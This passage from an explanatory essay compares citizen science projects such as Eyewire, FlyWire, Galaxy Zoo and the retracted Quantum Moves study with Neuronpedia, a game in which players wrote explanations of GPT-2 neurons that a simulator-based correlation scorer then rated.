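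For its weekly accuracy checks, Eyewire took the correct answer to be the players' own consensus after the Grim Reaper had corrected it. A player who made the same mistake as everyone else was marked wrong only if a member of staff noticed. If the test neuron was judged by the same standard, the comparison also makes the consensus look more accurate than it was, because the consensus was checked against a corrected version of itself.

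Voting works well when people make mistakes in different places, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them make in the same place. Eyewire had this problem with starburst amacrine cells. Their very thin branches can seem to end where they continue, and dark patches inside the cells look like cell boundaries. Novices tended to stop tracing too early, while experts kept searching because they knew that most cubes contain no ending.

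Adding more voters would not have helped, so in March 2013 Eyewire set up the "Starburst Challenge", a series of tutorial cubes taken from these cells. Only players who passed could trace the cells. They eventually did most of the tracing, and the Grim Reaper corrected just 8 per cent of their cubes.

The game did not work at all for bipolar cells. They had stained poorly and have very irregular shapes, and a cube was too small to show enough of the surroundings. Even the laboratory's experts could not trace them accurately one cube at a time. Instead, paid workers traced them in volumes about 100 times larger, with two people on each. About half a dozen of these workers were employed at any time, and each trained for 40 to 50 hours before their work counted.

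Kim and colleagues estimate that the laboratory's reconstructions had a precision of about 0.99 for starburst cells and 0.96 for bipolar cells. They think recall was somewhat lower, because a missing branch is harder to notice than an extra one. They presume that the players' cells were about as accurate after the Grim Reaper corrected them.

Both problems could easily turn up in work on AI models, as with the neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. An Eyewire expert who doubted that a branch had ended could look at more of the cell, but to check a feature, somebody has to know which other texts to try.

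Kim and colleagues thought a project should amplify the voices of experts within the crowd and help more people become experts, rather than replace experts with the wisdom of the crowd. By then Eyewire had more than 100,000 registered players, and the 100 most active had contributed about half of the completed cubes.

### How an eye detects motion

The 2014 study used the traces to work on a fifty-year-old question about how the retina detects the direction of motion. Light-sensitive cells in the retina respond equally to motion in every direction, but some of the cells that send signals to the brain respond more to one direction than to others. The wiring between them must produce this preference.

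Sensitivity to the direction of motion first appears in starburst cells. Their branches spread out from the cell body in every direction, and each branch responds more strongly to something moving outward along it than inward. Bipolar cells feed signals into these branches but have no preferred direction themselves. Some types of bipolar cell are slower than others. Kim and colleagues suspected that the slow types connect near the starburst cell's body and the fast types further out.

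Suppose the slow cells respond 75 milliseconds later than the fast ones, and a moving light takes 75 milliseconds to travel between them. When the light moves outward, it reaches the slow cells first, which makes up for their delay. Both signals reach the branch together and add up to a strong response. When the light moves inward, it reaches the fast cells first. It takes 75 milliseconds to get to the slow cells, which add their own 75-millisecond delay, so the signals arrive 150 milliseconds apart and the response is weak.

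To test this, the researchers measured how much surface each type of bipolar cell shared with the starburst branches at different distances from the cell body. A type called BC2 mostly touched the branches near the body, while another, BC3a, mostly touched them further out. Other laboratories had already found that BC2 lags BC3a by 50 to 100 milliseconds, so the wiring matched the prediction.

The evidence is indirect because the stain on the tissue did not reveal synapses, and two cells can touch without exchanging signals. The explanation of motion detection is therefore a model that fits the anatomy, and Kim and colleagues suggest recordings that could test it.

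According to Scientific American, nearly 2,200 Eyewire members helped with the tracing, but laboratory workers did more of it. Players traced 29 of the 79 starburst cells and laboratory workers traced 59, including nine that both groups traced. The laboratory workers also traced all 195 bipolar cells. As players took over more of the starburst cells, the laboratory could assign its workers to the bipolar cells, which only they could trace.

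### Almost four hundred ganglion cells

Eyewire's next big project was a survey of ganglion cells, the neurons that carry the retina's output to the brain. In *Digital Museum of Retinal Ganglion Cells with Dense Anatomy and Physiology*, Bae, Mu and colleagues (2018) report that players reconstructed 396 of these cells. Eyewire credited all 29,276 players as co-authors.

Many of the players came through a campaign by KT, a South Korean telecommunications company. KT paid for four months of television advertising, and the campaign included a six-week competition with $50,000 in prizes. Between October 2014 and July 2015, about 4,271 Korean players and 9,532 others submitted at least one real cube. The Korean players completed 879,713 cubes, a third of the total. They averaged about 206 each, compared with about 187 for the others, so the players KT recruited kept contributing after they registered.

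The researchers set aside 15 cells that were badly cut off or abnormal, and sorted the other 381 into 47 groups, mainly by the depth at which their branches spread. To check whether the groups were real cell types or just convenient divisions, they tested whether each group's branches covered the retina about evenly. A real type should do this, since otherwise the animal would have gaps in the part of its vision that depends on that type. Twenty-four groups passed, and six of those appeared to be new to science.

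Nobody has an equally good test for groups of features in a language model, which have no retina to cover.

### FlyWire and its shared map

FlyWire started from images of the whole brain of an adult female fruit fly, which another group had made public in 2018. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes the finished map, which contains 139,255 neurons and about 54.5 million synapses.

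In FlyWire, everyone worked on the same reconstruction of the brain, without dividing it into cubes or voting on changes. Software had already assembled large parts of each neuron. A proofreader examined a neuron, cut off anything that belonged to another cell, attached missing branches and marked the neuron as complete. Others could still edit it, and the system recorded each person's changes.

Unskilled editors could badly damage the map, so FlyWire restricted who could edit it. The organisers invited the top 100 Eyewire players to try it. New proofreaders did a tutorial and practised in the "Sandbox", a full copy of the brain where their edits affected nobody else. They could work on the real map only after a coordinator had tested them or reviewed their practice edits. The volunteers, who called themselves "Flyers", also wrote a visual guide to cell types, reviewed the scientific literature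 and built add-ons for the software.

Paid staff did most of the proofreading. They worked for Princeton and Cambridge universities and for two companies, SixEleven in the Philippines and Ariadne in Switzerland. Before working on the real map, they practised on an average of more than 200 cells each. Fly laboratories generally proofread the neurons they wanted to study, and the paid staff proofread most of the rest, starting with the neurons of the central brain and then taking the other pieces in order of their number of synapses.

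Volunteers proofread about 18,000 neurons, or 13 per cent of the total. If these were of average difficulty, proofreading them took about four of the 33 person-years that Dorkenwald and colleagues estimate for the whole brain. The true figure may be lower. The volunteers' training included a guide to the optic lobes, so many of their neurons may have been there, where neurons are on average a third as long as those in the central brain.

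The team extrapolated the figure of 33 person-years from 29,135 timed proofreading tasks, which averaged 79 seconds per edit. At that rate, the map's 3,013,513 edits would take about 66,000 hours, or 33 years of 2,000 working hours each. An earlier map of only part of a fly's brain had taken 50 person-years.

To check the quality, expert proofreaders went over 826 randomly chosen neurons again. They had mixed these with neurons that looked suspicious, and the reviewers did not know which were which. The original versions scored 99.2 per cent on F1, which combines precision and recall:

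F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The figure measures volume, so it can be high even when many of the neurons' thinnest twigs, which have very little volume, are missing. FlyWire's proofreaders concentrated on the thick "backbones" and usually left loose twigs alone. Since most of the receiving ends of synapses are on twigs, only 44.7 per cent of those ends are attached to a proofread neuron. Most strong connections still appear in the map, because they consist of many synapses and only some of these are needed to show the connection.

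Volunteers also annotated about 38,000 neurons with information such as the cell's type, after experts had trained them on particular types. FlyWire kept every annotation on display with its contributor's name, rather than computing a consensus, so anyone who disagreed knew whom to ask. One person might write that a neuron runs from the brain towards the body, another might recognise it as the giant fibre neuron, and a third might add its other names and references to published work. Dorkenwald and colleagues accept that many neurons therefore have no single precise name, but think the extra information is worth it.

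This would suit a model's features fairly well, since two labels for one feature can both be partly right. But FlyWire's annotators were mostly specialists or people trained by specialists. A fly neuron also usually has recognisable counterparts in the other half of the brain and in other flies, so a wrong name will eventually stand out when people compare them.

### Four months against ten years

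By the project's own comparison, volunteers finished as many neurons in four months of FlyWire as in ten years of Eyewire. Too much else had changed between the projects to attribute this thirtyfold difference in speed to using a few skilled people with a shared map instead of a crowd with a voting system.

FlyWire's neurons are smaller, averaging about 1.1 millimetres in length. The branches of Eyewire's 396 ganglion cells add up to about 1.52 metres, or 3.8 millimetres per cell. FlyWire also counted a neuron as finished even if many of its twigs were missing. Its volunteers were experienced players, whereas Eyewire's total includes the work of thousands of beginners.

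Eyewire II, a new map of the mouse retina, allows a better comparison because it includes the same kinds of cell. *Eyewire II* (Ströh, Ebert et al., 2026) reports that an average ganglion cell took about 9,250 proofreading actions in the original game and now takes 55 edits. The paper attributes this roughly 170-fold reduction to better segmentation by machine learning.

But some of it must come from the change of method. An "action" in the original game seems to be roughly one player's submission of one cube. Bae and colleagues' figures imply about 2.7 million submissions while players completed 263 cells, or about 10,000 per cell. If about five people traced every cube, letting one person do the work would cut the effort to a fifth, leaving a factor of about 34 to explain.

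Players of the original Eyewire also had to visit every cube along a branch, even where the software had made no mistakes, whereas Eyewire II's proofreaders go straight to the errors. This is partly because the game is better designed, but the new design makes sense only when the software is right most of the time. With the 2012 segmentation, proofreaders would have found errors almost everywhere.

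Better software therefore probably explains most of the gain, both directly and by allowing a more efficient way of working. How much the volunteers' skill added is unknown, because nobody seems to have given FlyWire's tools to a large group of beginners, or had Eyewire's veterans use the new tools on the old segmentation.

FlyWire needed three million edits to map an entire fly brain, whereas the original Eyewire campaign needed around 3.7 million actions for only 400 ganglion cells.

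### What is left for volunteers

Eyewire II covers almost a square millimetre of retina, about ten times the area of the original, and its stain, unlike the original's, reveals synapses. The area should contain around 100,000 neurons, and proofreaders finished more than 25,000 of them in twelve months.

| Type of cell | Median edits | Median minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Bipolar | 0 | 2 |
| Narrow-field amacrine | 14 | 19 |
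| Medium-field amacrine | 33 | 34 |
| Wide-field amacrine | 35 | 41 |
| Ganglion | 41 | 39 |

In 2014, neither players nor experts could trace bipolar cells in Eyewire's cubes. Now a proofreader typically checks one for two minutes and finds nothing to correct.

For some purposes, people do not need to proofread every cell. A detector found the synaptic ribbons, which are structures at the bipolar cells' output synapses, and the researchers used them to pick out about 42,000 likely bipolar cells, most of which nobody had proofread. Clustering software then sorted 95 per cent of these candidates into the 15 known types, and experts made some final corrections.

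For the other cell types, experts and software share the naming. Experts label some cells, and a classifier learns from those labels to predict the type of every cell. The experts then recheck the cells where its prediction differs from their label, so they spend their limited time on the doubtful cases. A project that labels features in AI models could do the same if it had people whose review was more reliable than the software's initial label.

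Larger brains will need still more automation. By 2024 researchers had used FlyWire's technology on pieces of mouse brain more than 50 times the volume of a whole fly brain, and the US National Institutes of Health had begun a project to map a whole mouse brain. If proofreading time grew in proportion to volume, a piece 50 times as large would take more than 1,600 person-years. The time may grow more slowly, because synapses are much sparser in a mouse's cortex, but hiring more proofreaders would clearly not be enough to map the whole brain.

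Even in the fly, more human effort now brings diminishing returns. Dorkenwald and colleagues calculate that raising the share of attached receiving ends from 44.7 to 50 per cent would require proofreading more than 700,000 additional fragments. They expect any large improvement to come from better images and better software.

Eyewire II still takes volunteers, and anyone can ask for access and training. But so far, 28 researchers, 72 paid specialists and only 11 volunteers have proofread its neurons. All 11 volunteers had proofread other brain maps before they started.

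## Why did some crowd science projects succeed and others stall?

Galaxy Zoo volunteers have a much easier task than those on Foldit or Eyewire. They look at a picture of a galaxy and say what shape it is. Most large galaxies are either spirals, with arms in a flat disc, or ellipticals, which are smooth and rounded. To find out why, astronomers need the shapes of a great many galaxies. Fortson, Masters and colleagues (2011) recount in *Galaxy Zoo* that Kevin Schawinski, a doctoral student at Oxford, inspected 50,000 by eye, but the Sloan Digital Sky Survey had photographed nearly a million.

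Schawinski and his colleague Chris Lintott put the pictures online in July 2007. They hoped for about 5,000 classifications a day, enough to classify every galaxy five times in three years. Volunteers sent in about 8 million in the first ten days, more than the whole plan required. By April 2008, over 100,000 people had taken part, and each galaxy had been classified an average of 38 times.

### Forty votes on a galaxy

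In most comparisons, the volunteers agreed with professional astronomers more than 90 per cent of the time. It helped that the question was coarse. In an earlier study that Fortson and colleagues describe, six experts sorted 830 galaxies on a finer scale, and all six agreed on only 1 per cent of them.

Volunteers also had to say which way a spiral's arms turned, and their votes were misleading. The researchers added mirror images of some galaxies to test for bias. Flipping a picture should swap the answers, but volunteers favoured "anticlockwise" for both sets. The excess therefore came from the volunteers or the website, perhaps because one button was easier to click. More votes would not have removed this bias, but the mirror images allowed the researchers to correct for it. A project that labels a model's features could use a similar check by mixing in pages of randomly chosen passages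 that have nothing in common.

The next version, Galaxy Zoo 2, asked about details such as bars and the number of spiral arms. Willett and Lintott (2013) report in *Galaxy Zoo 2* that volunteers made more than 16 million classifications of 304,122 galaxies, and that at least 90 per cent of those classifications agreed with professionals' answers.

These votes made good training data. Galaxy Zoo's own neural network, Zoobot, predicts what share of volunteers would choose each answer for a given picture. *Galaxy Zoo* (Pearson, Dickinson and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was used alongside volunteers in the Cosmic Dawn project. Volunteers first gave at least 40 votes to each of 16,671 pictures. Zoobot was trained on these votes and then screened 30,676 more pictures. If it was 90 per cent confident that fewer than a fifth of volunteers would report any features, it withdrew the picture.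 The researchers retrained it every week on the latest votes. It withdrew 78 per cent of the second batch early, and the average picture in that batch needed 14 votes.

Volunteers now supply an even smaller share of the classifications. Over a month, 9,976 volunteers labelled pictures from the Euclid space telescope. In *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)*, Walmsley, Huertas-Company and colleagues (2025) used those labels to adapt Zoobot, which then classified 378,000 galaxies by itself. Euclid should eventually provide detailed pictures of about 100 million galaxies. Collecting 40 votes for each would take more than 500 years at the rate of Cosmic Dawn, which collected four million classifications in just over six months.

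Zoobot still depends on the crowd. A companion paper with the same main title, *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)* (2025), reports that Zoobot's earlier training used 820,000 images and over 100 million volunteer votes. Because Zoobot learns to predict votes, it probably also learns the volunteers' mistakes, such as calling a distant galaxy smooth when its arms are too blurred to see. It is weakest on rare objects, which people can still help find. Cosmic Dawn found 51 new gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose mass bends the light of others behind them.

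### RNA in the laboratory

RNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, and it folds as some of them pair up. In the game Eterna, the player gets a target shape and a chain made entirely of one unit, adenine, and swaps in the others until the chain should fold into the target. Early puzzles are easy. *Power to the people* (Rowles, 2013) explains that players who reach 10,000 points may submit designs for the laboratory to make, and the developers then tell them how accurately each one folded. At 20,000 points, players can set their own puzzles.

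The points therefore limit how often an expensive check is used. Foldit's designers also had players' proteins made, and used the failures to correct the game's scoring. Eterna's players get the results themselves, so they can learn where the game's calculation goes wrong. They soon outperformed algorithms experts had written for the task, and researchers began building the players' rules into new algorithms. None of the top players Rowles interviewed had any higher-level scientific education. One of them had written a program that plays the game, and it ranked 30th.

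During the Covid pandemic, Eterna asked players to design RNA for vaccines that would not need ultra-cold storage. In *Gaming Cancer*, Yoshimi calls this challenge a success because vaccines are now more stable at room temperature, but concedes that it is tricky to attribute the improvement. Vaccine makers were working on the same problem, so the improvement alone doesn't show that players' designs caused it.

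### A puzzle inside a shooting game

Borderlands Science brought the work to people who were already playing *Borderlands 3*, a commercial shooting game. It opened in April 2020 as a puzzle on an arcade machine inside the game. Coloured tiles represent the units in genetic sequences from gut microbes. Players insert gaps to shift the tiles until matching colours line up, which gives an estimate of which parts of the sequences correspond. Biologists use such alignments to work out how microbes are related. The designers started with a puzzle that would suit the game and then fitted the scientific task to it.

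Sarrazin-Gendron and colleagues reported in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2024 that over 4 million players had solved more than 135 million puzzles. The combined alignment covered a million sequences and gave better estimates of the microbes' family tree than the leading software did. That comparison matters because a player's score measures only how well the tiles match.

### The sign error in Quantum Moves

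Quantum Moves, a game from Aarhus University in Denmark, seemed to show that amateurs could help even with quantum physics. In one design for a quantum computer, a focused laser beam called an optical tweezer carries single atoms from place to place. It must move quickly, but a careless movement disturbs the atom. The game drew the atom as a sloshing liquid. In the level "Bring Home Water", players moved a tweezer to a trapped atom, picked it up and carried it back.

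The measure of success is the fidelity,

F = |⟨φ|ψ(T)⟩|²

where ψ(T) is the atom's state when the allotted time T runs out and φ is the state it should be in. A fidelity of 1 is perfect. The researchers wanted at least 0.999 in the shortest possible time.

Sørensen, Pedersen and colleagues analysed about 12,000 attempts by 300 players in *Exploring the quantum speed limit with computer games* (2015). Their best automatic method, KASS, could not get below a duration of T = 0.29 (in simulation units) after about 740 million trials. They reached 0.20 by using players' attempts as starting points for an algorithm. They concluded that "players succeed where purely numerical optimization fails", and *Nature* published the result in 2016.

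There had been a warning sign in *Getting Humans to do Quantum Optimization* (2015), where the game's developers remarked with surprise that quite a large fraction of players seemed to beat the computer. If many casual players beat a program, and not just a few gifted ones who may have found something clever, there is probably something wrong with the program.

In *Can math beat gamers in Quantum Moves?* (2017), the physicist Dries Sels tried one of the simplest methods available. It divides the journey into, say, 40 steps and gives the tweezer a random position at each. It then takes the steps in random order, tries every allowed position for each one while holding the others fixed, and keeps the best. This repeats until nothing improves. Sels reports that the method found very good solutions in a few thousand trials, and that one pass through the steps took a few seconds on a laptop. He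 also calculated a route from theory, without any search, that beat almost all the players. The problem turned out to involve hardly any quantum effects. The best strategy was to carry the water without spilling it, which would explain why people were good at it.

Allan Grønlund, a computer scientist at Aarhus, repeated Sels's test and added two standard algorithms. In *Algorithms Clearly Beat Gamers at Quantum Moves* (Grønlund, 2019), all three algorithms beat every player. One algorithm was a version of the method behind KASS, so he asked the game's researchers for their code. Some of the researchers disputed his results, and he waited almost half a year for the code.

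Grønlund (2020), in *Explaining the poor performance of the KASS algorithm implementation*, traced the problem to one wrong sign in a formula. The error made KASS adjust the tweezer's strength in the direction that lowered the fidelity. KASS gradually turned the tweezer off, leaving nothing to carry the atom. With the sign corrected, KASS beat all the players' solutions. Grønlund also found that the researchers had improved the players' solutions with a different algorithm from the one they named, and that the players had discovered one strategy rather than the two credited to them.

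*Nature* retracted the paper on 22 July 2020 at its authors' request. Science News' *Gamers outperform computer at quantum task* now opens with a note quoting the retraction's statement that, because of the error, "the quantitative results reported are not valid". The researchers' own account, ScienceAtHome's *A mistake in numerical codes causes retraction of our Nature paper*, is slightly more favourable to the game. It puts the corrected algorithm roughly level with the combination of players and computer, whereas Grønlund's stronger claim is about the players' own solutions. On both accounts, the computer did not need the players. The researchers also admit that the problem was not computationally complex, and that the game did not steer players towards the hardest part of the problem.

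They had meanwhile built a second version with new code. Jensen, Gajdacz and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing human common sense for quantum control*, tested it on three problems. Players who could run an optimiser inside the game did about as well as the best standard methods on a computer cluster. Only the players' starting points, once the cluster had refined them, gave near-optimal results on all three problems.

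This is better evidence, but the main comparison is with random starting points, which an expert would seldom use. On the original problem, Grønlund had started from Sels's theoretical route and beaten all the players on the first try. Players may save an expert some thought on a new problem, but that is a smaller claim than the one *Nature* published.

### Most people come once

Every project of this kind depends on a few people doing most of the work. In *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications*, Sauermann and Franzoni studied the seven projects that opened in 2010 on Zooniverse, the website that grew out of Galaxy Zoo. Their daily records covered 100,386 participants over each project's first 180 days.

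On average, 73 per cent of participants never came back after their first day, and these people did 15 per cent of the work. The most active tenth did 79 per cent, ranging from 71 to 88 per cent across the projects. These top contributors did more mainly because they put in more hours. They also took 14 per cent less time per classification than the others, but they were not noticeably faster on their first day, so they seem to have sped up with practice.

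Together the volunteers gave 129,540 hours. At $12 an hour, a typical wage for an undergraduate research assistant in the United States, their work was worth about $1.55 million. The average was $222,000 per project, but the most successful project received nearly thirty times as much labour as the least successful. Sauermann and Franzoni also valued the finished classifications at the rates paid on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and got almost the same total. Neither estimate subtracts the cost of building a website and answering volunteers' questions.

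Going through every feature that Neuronpedia held in March 2025 just once would take nearly eight times as many hours as volunteers gave to all seven projects in half a year. Activity usually peaked soon after a project launched and then declined, apart from spikes when the organisers emailed volunteers or the press covered the project. New people kept joining, but not enough to replace those who left.

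The dropout rate also limits what a project can teach. Zooniverse participants spent an average of 7 to 26 minutes on each day they were active, depending on the project, while Eyewire's players were still improving after tens of hours. A task that takes even an hour to learn will lose most of its recruits before they become useful, unless the training is enjoyable or produces useful work.

### Five conditions

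The successes and failures so far suggest five conditions for a crowd project.

| Condition | A case that met it | A case that did not |
|---|---|---|
| The work divides into independent pieces | Galaxy Zoo, where each picture stands alone | Eyewire's bipolar cells, because one cube showed too little of the cell |
| Something outside the crowd can check an answer cheaply | Foldit's monkey-virus enzyme, with its X-ray data | Eyewire, where staff corrected the consensus by hand |
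| Newcomers can learn by doing | Eterna, with easy puzzles first and laboratory results later | Eyewire II, whose 11 volunteers had all proofread other brain maps before |
| People have an advantage over current software | Foldit in 2010, on several of its ten blind puzzles | Quantum Moves |
| Enough people want to stay | Galaxy Zoo, with new projects for more than 17 years | Citizen Sort, a classification game most of whose players quickly lost interest |

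These conditions make success more likely, but a project can sometimes make up for a missing one by spending money or expert time on what the crowd cannot do. Eyewire employed staff to overrule the crowd's vote and still produced good maps, and Eyewire II relies mostly on paid specialists. At some point, it becomes simpler to hire people for the whole job.

Answers from Quantum Moves players were easy to check because the simulation immediately calculated the fidelity of every attempt, and nobody disputes that the players' solutions worked as well as their scores indicated. But the researchers got the comparison with software wrong. People running a crowd project need to know that their volunteers' answers are right and that they could not have got those answers more easily without volunteers. To test the second point, they need a competent attempt at the automatic method, preferably by someone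 who wants it to win.

The human advantage over computers is the condition for success most likely to disappear. Foldit's players lost most of their advantage when AlphaFold arrived. Galaxy Zoo's volunteers used to classify every galaxy, and now they train a classifier and find unusual objects. Both projects survived because they had other work for volunteers. Nanocrafter, a game about assembling strands of DNA, is defunct. Yoshimi discusses it with Foldit and Eterna but does not explain why it ended.

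Two of the conditions conflict. Small independent tasks suit people who come once for ten minutes, and Sauermann and Franzoni think that tasks that need more coordination, like proving a theorem, limit how many people can usefully join in. But small tasks are also the easiest to automate. Harder tasks, where people might keep an advantage for longer, depend on the few volunteers who stay and learn.

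Six or seven projects are a small sample to base rules on, and the sample is biased because these projects are famous. Researchers rarely publish a paper about a game that attracts forty players and closes after a month. Quantum Moves is well documented because it first appeared to be a great success.

### Do points and leaderboards explain it?

Gamification, the use of points, levels and rankings to make work feel like play, is neither necessary nor sufficient for success, though people often credit it. Galaxy Zoo attracted over 100,000 people with little more than pictures and a few questions. Quantum Moves had levels, scores and about 10,000 players, but a paper based on its results was retracted.

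A game can bring in more people. Borderlands Science reached about forty times as many as the first Galaxy Zoo, and most of them had bought *Borderlands 3* to play a shooter. But they solved about 34 puzzles each, while Galaxy Zoo's volunteers cast about 340 votes each. A puzzle takes longer than a vote, so the difference in effort was less than tenfold. Sauermann and Franzoni expected games to show the same unequal pattern of contributions as Zooniverse, because a very small number of players had made most of the score improvements in Foldit and in Phylo, which, like Borderlands Science, is about aligning genetic sequences.

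Points have a stronger effect on how people work. Foldit's players ignored the electron density map until it counted towards the score. Even a simple tally of completed tasks may affect how people work. In earlier versions of Galaxy Zoo, a few volunteers labelled hundreds of pictures "star or artifact", mostly wrongly. Choosing that answer took them straight to the next picture, and Pearson and colleagues suggest that they wanted either to see more galaxies or to raise their classification counts. The behaviour disappeared when a later version, Cosmic Dawn, added a follow-up question after that answer.

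Volunteers usually give science as their main reason for taking part. In a study published in 2013, Raddick and colleagues surveyed nearly 11,000 Galaxy Zoo volunteers and found that their main motive was to contribute to research. Many Foldit players gave the same reason. One of Eterna's top players told Rowles that he would be almost as happy playing the puzzle game *Bejeweled*, but that the laboratory results brought him back. Another credited most of his success to players who had shared what they knew.

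Such answers are not fully reliable. People who reply to a survey are probably more enthusiastic than those who left after ten minutes, and they may say they want to help science because it sounds better than wanting to be ranked first. Rowles interviewed only a handful of top players, whom he reached through the developers.

Volunteers' behaviour is better evidence, and in Cosmic Dawn it mostly supports the same conclusion. Activity peaked at the end of November 2022, more than a month after the launch, when the organisers published the galaxies' coordinates and a viewer for exploring that part of the sky, so that volunteers could follow up what they had found. Press releases had little effect. Activity rose again near the end, which Pearson and colleagues attribute to more interesting pictures and a nearly full progress bar. Progress bars are a feature of games, but this one showed the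 whole project's progress and didn't rank volunteers.

The effect of credit is harder to assess. Eyewire and Quantum Moves both named their players as co-authors on papers, but that doesn't show whether anyone stayed because of it. To separate these influences, a project would have to give similar people the same task with and without points, and with and without news of what their work had achieved. On the present evidence, a game is a good way to recruit people and teach them the task, and the scientific purpose matters more to the minority who stay and do most of the work.

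## What happened when a game asked players to explain a language model's neurons?

In the summer of 2023 Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, built Neuronpedia, the most direct attempt so far at a Foldit for interpretability. He had gone to the charity 80,000 Hours for career advice, and it introduced him to William Saunders, who had devised the scoring method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) while at OpenAI. Lin had a working game three weeks after he started building prototypes. He hoped that millions of people would play it every day, as they do a crossword, and that AI companies would supply new models as new "campaigns". One early player wrote that it reminded them of Foldit and wished it the same success.

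### A turn

The first campaign covered one layer of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that was tiny even by 2023 standards. Each of the layer's 3,072 neurons was a puzzle. The player saw passages on which the neuron was most active, along with any explanations that GPT-4 or earlier players had written. The player could vote for an existing explanation, write a new one or skip the neuron. A new explanation received a score, and the player could see whether it scored higher than the best one so far.

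Skipping also earned a point. One player complained that this made the points meaningless, and Lin replied that if only votes earned points, people would be tempted to vote for bad explanations.

An advanced mode let players type their own text and see how the neuron responded. In the comments on Neuronpedia, one person describes using it to test a hunch about titles, with a sentence naming "Itherael the Archangel of Fate" and "Deckard Cain the Elder". The neuron activated on "the" in both names, though only weakly in the second.

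In the first version, players had to log in with an account from GitHub, a website for programmers, and logging in erased the answer they had just written. Some of the passages, which came from the web, were pornographic. Lin wanted to let players avoid neurons with such passages, but nearly every neuron had some, so he added a setting that hid the passages themselves.

By its public release, Neuronpedia had become a role-playing game with pixel art, potions and a leaderboard. Writing explanations was now called "Explain Mode". In the new "Dig Mode", players checked whether existing explanations were accurate and earned "Bones", which they could spend on hats for themselves and their pets. Lin hoped to use the results to score explanations, but he had not connected the two modes by the release. Players also want a score as soon as they write an explanation, but they would have to wait for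 others to review it.

### How the game scored an explanation

OpenAI's method uses one language model to explain another. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe its three steps. First, GPT-4 reads passages together with a neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation. A second model, the simulator, then reads only the explanation and some passages, and predicts the activation on each token. Finally, a formula compares the predictions with the real activations. In the game, the player wrote the explanation instead of GPT-4.

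The formula is the ordinary correlation coefficient,

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

where a is the real activation on a token, s is the simulator's prediction, and ā and s̄ are their averages over all the tokens. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real values, 0 means that there is no such relation, and a negative score means that they tend to move in opposite directions. Doubling every prediction makes no difference to the score, so the simulator only has to get the pattern right.

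Suppose a neuron responds to "cat", but only after a colour. Here are two short passages with invented numbers:

| | a | blue | cat | slept | the | black | cat | ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Predicted from "the word cat" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Predicted from "cat with a colour before it" | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

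For "the word cat", the top of the formula comes to 135 and the bottom to about 136, so the score is 0.99. The other explanation is more exact but scores lower, at 112.5 divided by about 130, or 0.86. It mentions colours, so the simulator also predicts some activity on "blue" and "black".

A third passage, "her cat ate fish", does not activate the neuron. The explanation "the word cat" leads the simulator to predict 10 for this cat as well, and that explanation's score drops to 0.77. The exact explanation leads the simulator to correctly predict no activation and scores 0.87, so this one counterexample reverses the order of the two explanations.

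The game rarely included such a counterexample. According to Neuronpedia's notes on its scorer, the simulator normally received the 20 passages on which the neuron was most active, each 64 tokens long. If the neuron needs a colour before "cat", nearly every cat in those passages will have one, so mentioning the colour doesn't improve an explanation's score.

### When the wrong answer won

Lin reported that the scorer tended to ignore a word's context, so "the word 'cat'" would often beat "cat with a color before it". The notes on the scorer list real cases. For one neuron, the top explanation was GPT-4's "female pronouns and related phrases", but the neuron responded to the token "she" only as the beginning of the word "shelled". Given this explanation, the simulator presumably predicted activity on "she", which was correct only by coincidence. A far better explanation by a player named turnippls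 scored lower. For another neuron, "the word 'time'" beat an explanation about spending a portion of one's time.

Players noticed that the score could favour wrong explanations. "The correct answer got a very low ranking," one wrote, and another complained about "GPT's incorrect answer, which scores more points". One apologised for filling a neuron's page with reworded versions of the same explanation to see which would score highest. Another had replaced a slightly better explanation with a worse one because the game had not counted the first as beating GPT-4. Foldit's players also worked towards a faulty score, but the biochemists could check the results against known structures or by making the proteins, and then correct the score.

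OpenAI's researchers had run into the same problem. Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron, and Gao was also the first to notice that GPT-4's explanations were too broad. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later used a feature of this kind to explain the flaw. If a feature responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", a simulator that marks every "stop" can still get a high correlation. The score mostly tests whether an explanation covers the neuron's activity, and only weakly tests whether it covers anything else.

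Lin published the scorer's code and asked for improvements. He suggested, among other things, replacing half of the top passages with random ones, and OpenAI's researchers had already used a similar mixture. Adding random passages is of limited help because, as Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, a random passage seldom contains the one thing that would expose a mistake. For example, if one passage in a thousand mentions a cat without giving its colour, ten random passages will include one about 1 per cent of the time.

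Players could already test a sentence like "her cat ate fish" in Neuronpedia's advanced mode, which ran GPT-2 on whatever they entered, but these tests did not affect anybody's score. On Neuronpedia's funding page, Lin wrote that, if he had the resources, he would like to re-score every explanation whenever somebody found a new text with high activation. That would have helped with explanations that were too narrow. To address the cat problem, the game would also have had to keep texts that did not activate the neuron, and perhaps reward players for finding them.

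### Twenty-four cents a guess

Each score cost about $0.24 at first, because the simulator had to predict activations for up to 1,280 tokens. Lin was paying for this himself, so he limited players to three new explanations a day, though he soon raised the limit to ten. One player reached the limit just as the game was becoming interesting. Another offered to continue without scores, and said they might well forget about the site in a few weeks.

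At $0.24 each, scoring 10,000 explanations would cost $2,400, which a small project can afford. But if a million people each wrote one explanation a day, scoring them would cost $240,000 daily. Most crowd projects get cheaper per answer as they grow, but Neuronpedia had to pay to score every explanation, including the bad ones.

This problem would have eased as scoring got cheaper. In July 2024 EleutherAI estimated that simulation with a cheap model cost $4,700 per million features, or less than half a cent each, though this was with five passages per feature instead of 20. People could have played for longer, but their scores would have been just as unreliable.

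### What "beating GPT-4" meant

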